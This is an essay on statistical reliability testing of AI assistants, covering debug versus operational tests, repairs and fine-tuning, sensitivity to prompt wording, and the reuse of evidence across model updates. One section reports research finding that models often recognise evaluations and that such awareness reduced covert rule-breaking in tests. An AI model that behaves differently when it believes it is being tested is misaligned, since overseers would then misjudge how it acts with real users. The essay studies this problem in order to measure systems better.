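A debug testing method can find many failures and still do little for reliability. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". Suppose an outdated tariff makes the gas supplier's assistant fail in 1% of conversations. The assistant also has 100 obscure weaknesses, each causing one failure in a million conversations. A debug test has a 0.2% chance of hitting any given weakness but only a 0.05% chance of hitting the tariff problem.

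After 1,000 debug tests, the supplier can expect to have repaired about 86 of the obscure weaknesses. But there is a 61% chance that it missed the tariff problem, so the expected probability of failure falls only from 0.0101 to 0.0061. After 1,000 operational tests, it would probably have repaired only the tariff problem, and the expected probability of failure would be 0.0001.

The better method can also depend on how long testing continues. In an example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has 20 classes of input, each containing one failure region. One region causes a failure in every 1,000 demands, and the other 19 each cause one in every 10,000. Debug tests are divided equally among the classes. They hit the first region in 5% of the tests of its class, but hit each of the others in only one of every 100,000 tests of its class.

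| Total tests | Failure probability after operational testing | Failure probability after debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00250 | 0.00226 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

Debug testing does better at first because it quickly finds the largest failure region. After that it finds almost nothing, while operational testing keeps finding the smaller ones. A team could gain by switching to operational testing around the 1,318th test, but it wouldn't know when to switch, because the right point depends on regions it hasn't found.

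Frankl and colleagues also ask how a tester should spread a fixed total detection rate over the regions. Suppose one region is ten times as large as another, and each test has a 10% total chance of hitting one or the other. With ten tests, the tester should look only for the larger region. With 100, the best detection rates are about 6.1% for the larger region and 3.9% for the smaller. With 1,000, the best rates are almost equal. A tester with more tests should therefore give more attention to small regions, because the tests will almost certainly find the large one anyway.

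These sums weight each region only by how often it causes failures. To minimise risk, the supplier can also multiply each region's term by the severity of its failures. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 mentions a smell of gas in passing, the assistant always overlooks it, and the severity is 1,000. This region adds 0.1 to the risk per demand. A set of 1,000 operational tests would have a 90% chance of missing the region. If debug testers wrote 100 conversations, each with a 5% chance of hitting the region, the chance of missing it would be only 0.6%.

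Debug testing is also the only realistic way to find further failures once a system is extremely reliable, since operational tests would almost never reveal one. But Frankl and colleagues point out that debug tests can't demonstrate that level of reliability, and that the failures they find may still be too rare to matter.

### Why counting faults misleads

The best-known evidence that faults differ greatly in importance comes from Edward Adams, who studied faults that customers reported in nine large IBM software products between 1975 and 1980. Many of these faults would each cause a failure on a given installation only about once every 5,000 years, on average. Customers still reported them within a few years because so many installations were running.

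Zhao shows that removing 100 "5,000-year faults", each of which causes a failure about once every 5,000 years, prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year in each installation. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

Recent papers give different figures for how common the rarest faults were. Zhao puts them at about a third of the total, and Zhao and colleagues at over 60%. Ladkin (2005) supports the lower figure, stating in *Taking Software Seriously* that a third of the reports concerned faults expected to cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years (60,000 months) of operation. The higher figure fits Adams's two rarest groups combined, with the second-rarest having an average interval between failures of about 1,600 years.

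Ladkin draws a mistaken conclusion from the correct figure. He argues that because statistical testing can't find these faults, it can find only the faults behind, at most, two-thirds of failures. These faults are a third of the total, but they don't cause a third of the failures. Suppose a program has 100 faults, including 34 5,000-year faults and one five-year fault. Even if the other 65 never caused a failure, the 34 rare faults would account for only about 3% of failures.

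Much testing research also counts faults without weighting them. Miranda and Bertolino (2017) note in *An assessment of operational coverage* that nearly all studies of code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, measure success this way. As a result, little is known about how coverage relates to reliability in use. They propose giving more weight to code that users run often. In experiments on three text-processing and compression programs, each with 500 invented usage profiles, this weighted coverage was better than ordinary coverage at predicting whether the next operational test would pass.

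Weighted coverage helps little with a language model, which runs essentially the same code for every request. But the supplier can rank the model's known failures by the frequency and severity of the demands that trigger them. A report that developers fixed 86 problems would be much more informative if it also included how many failures those problems caused.

### Incomplete and harmful repairs

The formulas assume that a repair removes one whole region and adds no new failures. Suppose instead that it removes a share r of the region and causes new failures in a share a of demands. If D is the probability that testing finds the region, and the supplier makes only one repair, the expected probability of failure is

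q − D(rq − a)

If the repair is perfect, r is 1 and a is 0, and the expression becomes q(1 − D), as before. Otherwise, even if the tests are certain to find the region, the probability of failure after the repair is (1 − r)q + a. The repair makes the system more reliable only if rq is greater than a.

A repair to a small failure region is more likely to cause more failures than it prevents. Suppose a repair fixes 60% of the failures in a region but causes new failures in 0.1% of demands. If the region originally caused failures in 0.5% of demands, the repair reduces the total to 0.3%. If it caused them in 0.01%, the repair raises the total to about 0.1%, ten times the original rate.

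Debug testing is especially prone to this problem because it can find many small regions. In the example of the debugger's nightmare, 86 repairs of obscure weaknesses prevent 86 failures per million conversations. If each repair also caused one new failure in 100,000 conversations, the repairs would together add 860 failures per million. The supplier would do better to leave most of these weaknesses alone, unless their failures were severe.

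Frankl and colleagues note that knowing which class a failed test came from may help a developer locate the problem, but may also lead them to repair only the part of the failure region inside that class. Suppose a tester finds that the assistant misses gas leaks in messages full of misspellings, and the developer adds a spelling corrector. If the real problem is that the assistant overlooks anything mentioned late in a long message, it will still fail on most of the region.

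### Whether retraining repairs a region

Developers can repair a language model by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing its training on selected examples. The supplier could write good answers for the conversations its assistant got wrong and train the model on them. The strict definition of a fix suits this kind of repair poorly. If fine-tuning lowers a request's chance of failure from 50% to 1%, the request doesn't count as fixed because it can still fail.

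The supplier can instead compare the chance of failure on each demand before and after the change, weighted by how often the demand occurs:

Σ P(x)[F_before(x) − F_after(x)]

This sum equals rq − a, where rq is the total improvement and a is the total deterioration. It holds wherever the improvements occur, which is useful because fine-tuning can affect requests unlike those in the training examples. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can often work out which inputs use that line. But fine-tuning adjusts numerical parameters that the model uses for many different requests, so a developer can't normally tell from the changes which answers will get better or worse.

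A model can still fail on inputs very similar to the failures its developer trained it on. Angell and colleagues' rewordings of harmful requests show why success on one wording is weak evidence of success on another, although they didn't retrain any model.

Repeating the tests that found the failures can make a repair look better than it is. Suppose 40 of a red team's 200 attacks succeed, and the developer fine-tunes the model on all 40. The model might then withstand all 200 attacks, even if the training prevented only 60% of the related failures that customers encounter. If those failures originally occurred in 0.5% of conversations, they would still occur in 0.2%.

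A fairer test is to train on 20 of the successful attacks and keep the other 20 for checking. If the repaired assistant handles 12 of those 20 correctly, the estimate of r is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. This estimate still applies only to the kinds of failure the red team finds. The attacks should also be split so that none in one group is just a rewording of an attack in the other.

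To find new failures that retraining has caused elsewhere, the supplier needs a separate sample from the operational profile. It can run both versions of the assistant on the same 1,000 conversations and count those where the result changes. Suppose the new version succeeds on 12 that the old one failed, but fails on 5 where the old one succeeded. The estimated improvement is 0.7 percentage points, but if the versions were equally reliable, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. Some of the 17 changes may also be due to randomness in the model's answers. Running the old version twice on the same conversations would show how many changes to expect from randomness alone.

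Because only about ten of the 1,000 conversations would be emergencies, the new version could do clearly better overall despite a serious new failure in emergencies. The supplier should therefore also compare the two versions on a larger set of emergencies, including kinds that the old version handled correctly.

### Filters and other outer safeguards

The supplier could leave the model unchanged and add a filter that transfers conversations about suspected gas leaks to a human. Here r is the share of the assistant's failures that the filter intercepts, and a comes mainly from conversations that it transfers unnecessarily. The supplier can estimate how many conversations the filter would transfer by running it on past ones, without generating or judging any new answers.

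Suppose the filter catches 80% of the emergencies that the assistant would mishandle, and also transfers 0.5% of other conversations. Suppose also that humans correctly handle every emergency they receive, and that each unnecessary transfer counts as a failure with a severity of 1. The filter then makes the service much safer, because the risk per demand falls from 1.06 to about 0.27. It also makes the service less reliable, because the probability of failure on demand rises from 0.0235 to about 0.0275.

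The filter prevents failures only if it catches emergencies that the assistant gets wrong. As with a second judge, it does not help if it misses the same cases, such as leaks mentioned in passing. The supplier should test the filter on emergencies that the assistant has already mishandled, because a high catch rate on ordinary leak reports may not carry over to them.

A filter's effects are easier to predict than fine-tuning's because it changes only the conversations it intercepts. It also suits failures that share a recognisable subject, such as gas leaks. It is much less useful for wrong answers about bills, because it would have to determine whether each answer was correct. To fix those, the supplier has to correct the source documents, change the model's instructions or retrain the model, and then check for new failures.

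## Whether inputs in one class are equivalent for a learned model

Testers hope that a system will handle all the inputs in a class alike. If the gas supplier's assistant handles one report of a leak correctly, the supplier would like to conclude that it will do the same for similar reports. Engineers can sometimes justify that conclusion for a conventional program by reading its code, but for a learned model they mostly have to rely on testing.

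### Reasons to expect the same behaviour

Hamlet and Taylor explain that testers of conventional programs can form classes from the requirements, the code and even the programmers' fears. They can combine these sources, for example by grouping inputs that need a certain feature and use a suspect data structure. Testers can learn from the requirements which inputs the program should treat the same way, and can check in the code which inputs it does treat the same way.

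Zhao gives the example of a calculator that ignores spaces. It returns the same answer for "17+25" and "17 + 25" because it discards the spaces before calculating, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the program. A language model has no comparable step. It receives two wordings of a question as different sequences of tokens, and the difference can affect every later calculation.

The supplier can still write requirements, for example that every report of a suspected leak must go to a human. Those reports then form a class with one correct response. But the supplier can't tell from the model's code which of those reports the model treats alike.

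### The same question in different formats

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing. *Test-retest reliability* is high if repeating a prompt gives the same result. *Parallel-forms reliability* is high if versions of a prompt that should be equivalent give the same result. A class of inputs is homogeneous only if both are high.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capitalisation of the word "Question", the punctuation after it and the numbering of the answer options. Across the models and 53 tasks, with ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task differed by 76 points between two formats.

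*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on similar tasks and formats. On ten tasks, the average gap was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, both small models, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. Even the two large models had gaps of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Asking them each question in several formats and taking the majority answer reduced their average gaps to 2.8 and 1.8 points.

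Some of the older figures probably reflect the scoring method more than the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested the small model Gemma-2 on school science questions with 12 prompt templates. When they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 28 points. When another language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability scoring, so the objection applies to their results too.

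It doesn't establish equivalence, however. Hua and colleagues also had people check 12 answers, one per template, to each of 300 questions. Only 73% of the questions had answers that were all correct or all incorrect. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

A stable average can hide many changes in individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to reword questions from four test sets, then gave every version to 13 models, with deterministic settings to limit random variation. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The "majority result" is the most common result across all wordings of a question.

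| Test set | Accuracy with original wording | Accuracy of majority result | Questions where original and majority results differ | Questions with differing results among wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 14% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 5% | 8% |

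On SimpleQA, the result changed on about one question in seven, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so the two accuracy figures are almost identical. The scoring for the two factual sets also had a category for questions the model declined to answer, so not every change was from right to wrong. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the question. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test set.

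*SecJev* (2026) reports the same cancellation in models making computer-security decisions. Rewording 1,400 questions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point for each of four model sizes. In one model, accuracy fell from 95% to 89% on one task and rose from 88% to 95% on another, for a net loss of one answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in four models' overall behaviour across 262 reworded prompts, but individual answers could have changed without affecting the overall rate.

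Because the averages are steady, an unusual choice of wording may not distort a supplier's estimate of its probability of failure on demand by much. The steady averages give much weaker support for treating one good answer about a gas leak as evidence about the answer the next customer who reports one will get.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two sources of variation. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

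variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance among versions of the same question

Suppose two assistants each answer 90% of requests correctly. The first always fails on a tenth of the questions, however customers word them, and never fails on the others. All of its variance of 0.09 is between questions, so one test per question is enough. The second fails on a tenth of the wordings of every question. All of its variance is within questions, so a single test of a question can't show how often the assistant fails on it.

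Real models are somewhere in between. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for more than a quarter of the variance for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about half for most of the open models. These figures are upper limits on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and couldn't separate that effect from the randomness of the models' answers. Their changes included typing errors and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases.

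The kind of change made to an input matters a great deal. For each kind, Romanou and colleagues measured the largest fall in accuracy, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points, while paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points from damaged words and 5.7 from paraphrases. Paraphrases written by a language model may be unusually easy, since they tend to standardise the language. A frightened customer typing on a phone will probably write something closer to the damaged text.

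A wording that causes trouble in a question about tariffs may be harmless in one about meter readings, so the supplier can rarely put bad wordings in a class of their own. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that across four models, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, and a single template was seldom the best or the worst for all examples.

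Extra wordings of a question, like repeated runs, usually add less information than new questions, so the supplier need not test every question in many wordings. If a quarter of the variance lies within questions and the supplier draws the wordings from those that customers use, testing 200 questions in five wordings each gives an estimate only as precise as testing 250 questions in one wording each. Testing several wordings is more useful for diagnosis, or for a question so important that the supplier needs to know its individual failure rate.

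### Whether the effect has shrunk

Large recent models are less sensitive to layout than small ones, and better scoring has removed some of the apparent sensitivity. Sensitivity to wording has fallen less clearly. Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest models in early 2026 generally handled reworded instructions only modestly better than earlier ones, and that differences between models remained large.

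Evidence on the models of late 2026 is thin. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent an alien creature and scored its novelty. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 with the original prompt and between 3.80 and 6.57 with five rewordings. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.07 with the original and between 2.13 and 5.07 with the rewordings. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with the original prompt, but GPT-6 Astra beat it with two of the rewordings. Each score is based on only ten answers, and one rewording slightly changed the task by adding that the creature had "evolved" on its planet. An open-ended creative task also allows more variation than a question about a bill. The results are a reason to keep checking new models, but they don't show how often rewording would cause a failure in customer service.

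### What 187 passed tests leave open

The 187 tests that the square-root rule gave the routine class would probably have missed the carbon monoxide reports. They have only about a 1.9% chance of revealing any other failure that affects one routine request in 10,000, and a 50% chance would take about 6,900 tests. Better severity weights would help only if they gave the class far more tests.

Defining the class better would help much more. If all the failing requests belong to a recognisable group that makes up 1% of the class, the failure rate within that group is 1%, and 187 tests of that group would have an 85% chance of revealing it. But if the supplier splits the class into 100 equal topics and spreads the 187 tests evenly among them, the chance remains about 1.9%. The gain comes entirely from knowing which group to test, so researchers have looked for ways to find such groups for learned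 models.

### Neurons and clusters

*DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, a measure modelled on code coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. A tester can then look for inputs that activate the neurons not yet covered.

Each input activates many neurons, so the groups of inputs that activate different neurons overlap. Hamlet and Taylor discuss the same problem for statements in a program. If the inputs that run one statement all fail and those that run another all succeed, no input can run both. Two overlapping groups can therefore both be homogeneous only if every input in them has the same outcome. There is also little reason to expect inputs that activate the same neuron to succeed or fail together.

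In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests that increased neuron coverage. These tests detected fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks' outputs towards a narrower range of answers.

Another approach groups inputs by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text or image. Inputs with similar embeddings usually have similar content, so a program can cluster them without anyone writing definitions. But Zhao warns that similar embeddings don't establish that two inputs require the same behaviour from the model. "I can smell gas" and "I can't smell gas any more" share nearly all their words and could easily end up in the same cluster, although the supplier might want different answers.

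Embeddings can still help testers choose a representative sample, as Li and colleagues did with images. This doesn't require a model that fails on one image to fail on its neighbours too.

### Searching for weak subgroups

A program can also look for clusters of inputs on which a model fails unusually often. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested such a method, *Domino* (2022), on 1,235 cases with a known weak subgroup, using photographs, medical images and other medical data. It correctly identified 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The method is useful for debug testing, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the known weaknesses.

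These searches start from known failures, so they can't find a weakness that no test has exposed. They can also produce false alarms. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of requests in every one of 200 clusters, and the supplier has 50 results for each. By chance alone, there is a 91% probability that at least one cluster will have seven or more failures, a rate of at least 14%. Treating those same results as proof of a weakness would be, in Hamlet and Taylor's comparison, painting the target around the arrow. The supplier should therefore draw fresh tests from any suspicious cluster before reporting its failure rate or changing the assistant.

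### Written lists of tasks and harms

The supplier's three classes come from a simple written taxonomy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use written classes in HIP-LLM, and leave the choice of taxonomy to the assessor. They assume that success rates cluster within a domain, which is a weaker assumption than homogeneity. The assessor can partly check it by comparing test results for related classes.

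A written class is more practical than a cluster because the supplier can explain it to a regulator, estimate how often it occurs and assign a severity to its failures. But the model may still perform differently on inputs in the same class. The health assistant recognised strokes but underestimated diabetic ketoacidosis, even though any doctor would consider medical emergencies a sensible class.

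For a learned model, classes are best used to assign frequencies and severities, and a written taxonomy works well for this. The supplier should assume that failures vary within each class and choose the number of tests to allow for this. If testing or experience suggests a specific weakness, such as in handling leaks that customers mention late in a long message, the supplier can add a class for it.

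### A distribution of wordings inside each demand

Testers usually write one version of each question, but customers don't. Zhao proposes adding a second distribution to the operational profile to describe the different ways in which users express the same demand. For class i, the failure rate becomes

θᵢ = Σ P(d | i) × Σ K(x | d)F(x)

Here P(d | i) is demand d's share of class i, K(x | d) is the share of customers with that demand who use wording x, and F(x) is the probability that wording x leads to a failure. The inner sum is the failure rate for one demand over all its wordings. Subtracting it from 1 gives the demand's *local probabilistic robustness*.

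Suppose customers want to know why their bill has doubled. The figures below are invented.

| How customers ask | Share of customers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A short, plain question | 70% | 1% |
| A message with spelling mistakes | 20% | 5% |
| A long message about several problems | 10% | 20% |

The failure rate for the demand is 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.7%, so its local robustness is 96.3%. A tester who used only the plain question would estimate a failure rate of 1%.

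Justifying the shares is the difficult part. Zhao suggests studying users' past edits, alternative wordings that occur naturally, and wordings people give when asked to express a particular request. If the shares remain uncertain, the supplier can report the worst result over a plausible range. If long messages made up between 5% and 25% of the total, with the share of plain questions adjusted to compensate, the failure rate would be between about 2.8% and 6.6%.

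Zhao also warns against counting this variation twice. If the supplier draws its tests from real messages, those tests already contain the various wordings in roughly the right proportions, so the observed failure rate needs no adjustment.

Zhao and others had earlier applied the same reasoning to image classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). They divided the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, they estimated how often its inputs occur in use and how likely the classifier is to mislabel them, then multiplied the two estimates and added the products across all cells. This is the usual sum of pᵢθᵢ, with each class so small that all the images in it should have the same correct label.

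The main obstacle is the number of cells. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's brightness range in half would produce 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. Testers can examine only a minute fraction of them, and estimating how often the rest occur requires further assumptions. The approach is even harder to apply to text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a tiny change to a pixel rarely alters what an image shows.

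### When a model recognises a test

A test conversation can have the right subject and realistic wording but still differ from real use in a way that affects the model. It may contain an implausibly tidy story, a fictional company or a request that only a tester would make. If the model responds differently when it detects such signs, the test no longer represents the same demand in real use.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models a mixture of tests and real interactions. Given one test and one real interaction, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often.

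Recognising a test matters for risk only if it changes a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found evidence that awareness of being tested reduced covert rule-breaking by models. Test results would then understate how often such behaviour occurs in use. The effect is probably much smaller for ordinary mistakes, since detecting a test doesn't give a model facts it lacks, such as a tariff.

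Let α be the share of tests that the model recognises, θ_r its failure rate on those tests, and θ_u its failure rate otherwise. The expected failure rate in the test record is

αθ_r + (1 − α)θ_u

If the assistant mishandles 10% of real emergencies but only 2% of simulated ones it recognises as tests, and it recognises half the tests, the measured failure rate will be about 6%. The supplier would estimate that emergencies contribute 0.6 to the risk per demand instead of 1.0. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Importance sampling can't correct it either, because the weights adjust for how often each demand occurs, not for how the model responds to signs of a test.

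### Tests drawn from real use

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. *WildBench* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 tasks from more than a million logged conversations with chatbots. For leading models on hard tasks, one of its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with ratings based on human votes. The score is therefore a good way to rank models, but it isn't an operational failure rate, because the researchers deliberately favoured challenging tasks.

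Developers can also replay their own users' conversations to a new model, after removing personal details, and judge its replies. OpenAI researchers described this approach in December 2025 as a way to avoid models recognising tests. Users' real messages contain fewer of the signs that reveal an invented test. Replaying a random sample also reproduces the mix of subjects and wordings that users produce, so nobody has to estimate K.

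The gas supplier is limited mainly by how few rare conversations it receives. With 100,000 conversations a month, 1% of them emergencies, it would need about 19 days to collect the 626 emergencies that the square-root rule requires, and it would have none before launch. The supplier could begin with invented emergencies, replace them with real ones as they arrive, and compare the failure rates of the two groups. A large difference would suggest that the invented emergencies were too easy, too hard or too obviously tests.

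Long conversations are difficult to replay. If the old assistant asked for a meter reading and the new one asks for an account number, the customer's next logged message no longer fits. The supplier can judge the new assistant's reply at that point, but it needs a live or simulated customer to judge the outcome of the whole conversation.

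## Model updates and changing use: when test evidence expires

The gas supplier's 1,000 tests apply to one version of its assistant, one pattern of use and one way of judging answers. If customers start asking different things, the class shares pᵢ change. If the supplier or its model provider updates the assistant, the class failure rates θᵢ may change. If the supplier replaces its judge, the recorded failure rates change even though the service doesn't. Zhao recommends distinguishing these changes because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment.

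### From one city to another

Haensel and colleagues, whose square-root rule assigned 626 of the 1,000 tests to emergencies, studied how estimated risk changes with use. They simulated self-driving cars that started in Lübeck, Germany, and later also drove in Chandigarh, India. The cars covered more than 6,334 kilometres. They clustered the data into 200 classes by planned path and the car's position, speed and direction, then gradually raised Chandigarh's share of the driving from zero to half.

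They began with about 1.8 million tests, enough by their calculation to keep the estimated risk in Lübeck below 0.0001. As the profile changed, they compared three strategies for adding tests:

- *Maintain the limit*: run more tests only when the new profile would push the estimated risk above 0.0001. This took almost no tests while the cars stayed in Lübeck, many as Chandigarh's share grew, and fewer again as the profile settled.
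- *Add a fixed number*: keep adding a small, constant number of tests (the paper mentions 200, or 0.01% of the initial total). The estimated risk stayed below the limit for a while but eventually exceeded it.
- *Combine the two*: add the fixed number, plus any further tests needed to stay below the limit. This kept the estimated risk lower than the fixed number alone did, and corrected more strongly when the risk rose quickly.

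Another 200 tests can matter even after 1.8 million if they cover a class that never occurred in Lübeck. Such a class has no tests, so its estimated failure rate is 1/2. If it makes up 0.1% of driving in the new profile, it adds 0.0005 to the overall estimate, five times the entire limit. After 200 passed tests of that class, it adds only 0.000005.

As noted earlier, the 1.8 million tests fit the paper's formula only if the limit applies to driving after a tyre has burst. On that reading, the experiment shows a developer can keep the estimate below a limit. It does not show that this prevents accidents, because the formula assumes every test passes. The researchers also appear to have defined the classes using data from both cities. A developer entering an unfamiliar city would have to define them without data from it, and might miss a kind of street the old city lacked.

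### When customers ask different questions

The same calculation works for the gas supplier. Suppose all 187 routine, 187 account and 626 emergency tests passed, which gives an estimated risk of 0.025. In a cold winter, emergencies rise from 1% to 4% of conversations and routine requests fall from 90% to 87%. The estimated risk becomes

0.87/189 + 0.9/189 + 40/628 = 0.073

where each numerator is a class's share times its severity. The estimate has nearly tripled, although the assistant is the same and the supplier has run no new tests.

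To bring the estimate back to 0.025, the supplier needs about 1,640 more passed tests: 112 routine, 117 account and 1,411 emergency. Haensel and colleagues use a shortcut that adds tests only to classes whose frequency has risen. With this shortcut, the supplier would need about 1,860 tests, all of them emergency. The shortcut requires 13% more tests because the last few hundred emergency tests reduce the estimate less than a few tests of the other classes would.

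Old test results are still useful when only the use changes. The supplier can recalculate the estimate with new weights without running new tests, and if emergencies fall back to 1% in spring, the extra tests will bring the estimate down to 0.011. But if the assistant mishandles one emergency in ten, the true risk per demand rises from 1.06 to 4.06 in winter, however many tests the supplier adds.

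Old results also lose relevance if the demands within a class change. In winter, the emergency class might include many more reports of carbon monoxide from old boilers. Tests drawn mostly from reports of a gas smell would then no longer represent the class, and changing the class weights would not correct this.

The supplier can usually detect a change in the shares quickly, because it only has to sort conversations by subject, not judge the answers. With 100,000 conversations a month, it would see about 33 emergencies a day at the normal share of 1%, and about 133 if the share rose to 4%. However, its estimate also depends on how much old data it includes. Haensel and colleagues add new demands to all the earlier ones. If the supplier did this after a year at 1%, a month at 4% would raise its estimate only to 1.2%. Counting only the latest month would give 4%, but with more random variation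 for rare classes. Haensel and colleagues leave how to weight old data to future work.

### When the judge changes

Suppose the supplier replaces a judge that misses 20% of severe failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations with one that misses 10% and wrongly flags 2%. If the true rate of severe failures stays at 1.8%, the recorded rate rises from about 2.4% to 3.6%. Anyone comparing the two records would think the assistant had got worse.

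A change of judge is the easiest change to correct if the supplier has kept its test conversations. The supplier can run the old and new judges on the same transcripts, have experts review the disagreements and recalculate the old failure rates. If the judge is a hosted language model, the supplier may need to repeat this check regularly, because the model can change without notice.

Sometimes nobody can establish which kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) proposes a solution based on conservative Bayesian inference. If a vehicle has had two failures and each could be either of two kinds, the assessor calculates the confidence for all three possible splits and reports the lowest.

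### Reusing evidence from an earlier version

Haensel and colleagues restart their method with each new version of the software. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the safety standard IEC 61508 is similarly strict, accepting past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too harsh, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. The old record is still relevant after such a change, but it is hard to say by how much.

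Regulators already use informal versions of this argument. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, put the argument into mathematical form. The assessor states a probability that the new version is no more likely to fail than the old one, and may also state how reliable the old version is. The method then finds the highest expected failure probability that these statements allow.

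If the old version is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the worst case is

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.001) = 0.1009

The figure is this high because the remaining 10% allows for a new version that always fails. A few passed tests make that very unlikely. In the table, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The last column shows the estimate for someone who ignores the old version and starts with a uniform prior.

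| Passed tests of the new version | Worst case if 90% sure it is no worse | Worst case if 99% sure it is no worse | Estimate when starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00010 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the worst cases allow for many priors and the last column assumes only one. They still show that old evidence is very useful after ten tests but makes little difference after 1,000. More tests never bring the worst case below 0.001, because the assessor has given no reason to think either version is better than that. The worst case can fall further if the assessor also gives the old version some chance of never failing.

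Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's estimated failure rates as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version is equally likely to fail once in ten demands or once in 10,000, and a repair reduces the higher rate to one in 1,000. After the new version passes 1,000 tests, a tester using the old prior would rule out the higher rate and estimate one failure in 10,000 demands. But the repair has also made the higher rate harder to detect, because a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. The correct estimate is therefore 3.6 failures in 10,000 demands.

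A very long record without accidents can also weaken the case that a system is safe in a new setting. Salako and colleagues give an example in which a developer moves a self-driving car from one city to another and wants to be 95% sure that it causes fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles in the new city. The developer is already 90% sure that the rate is at most one in 10 billion miles in each city. Without evidence from the old city, the car must drive 75.5 million miles in the new one without a death. If the developer is also 95% sure that the new city is no more dangerous, and the car has driven 460 million miles in the old one without a death, one of their formulas reduces the requirement to about 17 million miles. But if the car has driven 10 billion miles in the old city without a death, the requirement rises to about 112 million.

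This happens because 10 billion clean miles suggest that the car almost never fails in the old city. The developer's 5% doubt includes the possibility that the car is nearly perfect there but much worse in the new city, and the long record fits that possibility better than a rate of one in 10 billion in both places. To avoid this result, the developer would need evidence that a car so good in one city can't be so much worse in the other.

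### How sure a supplier can be that an update is no worse

The probability c should depend on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues accept very high confidence when developers add an independent safety monitor, because the new system should fail only on demands where the old one already failed. For ordinary repairs, they would limit the confidence according to how often similar repairs have made systems less reliable. If 3 of a supplier's last 20 updates made its assistant worse, the supplier could hardly be more than about 85% sure that the next one won't.

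Retraining a language model gives even less basis for a strong claim, because it can change answers unrelated to the problem it was meant to fix. The supplier also needs to make a separate claim for each important class, because an update can reduce failures overall while increasing the risk. Suppose an update halves the failure rate on routine requests to 1% but doubles the rate on emergencies to 20%. The probability of failure on demand falls from 0.0235 to 0.0155, but the risk per demand nearly doubles, from 1.06 to 2.05.

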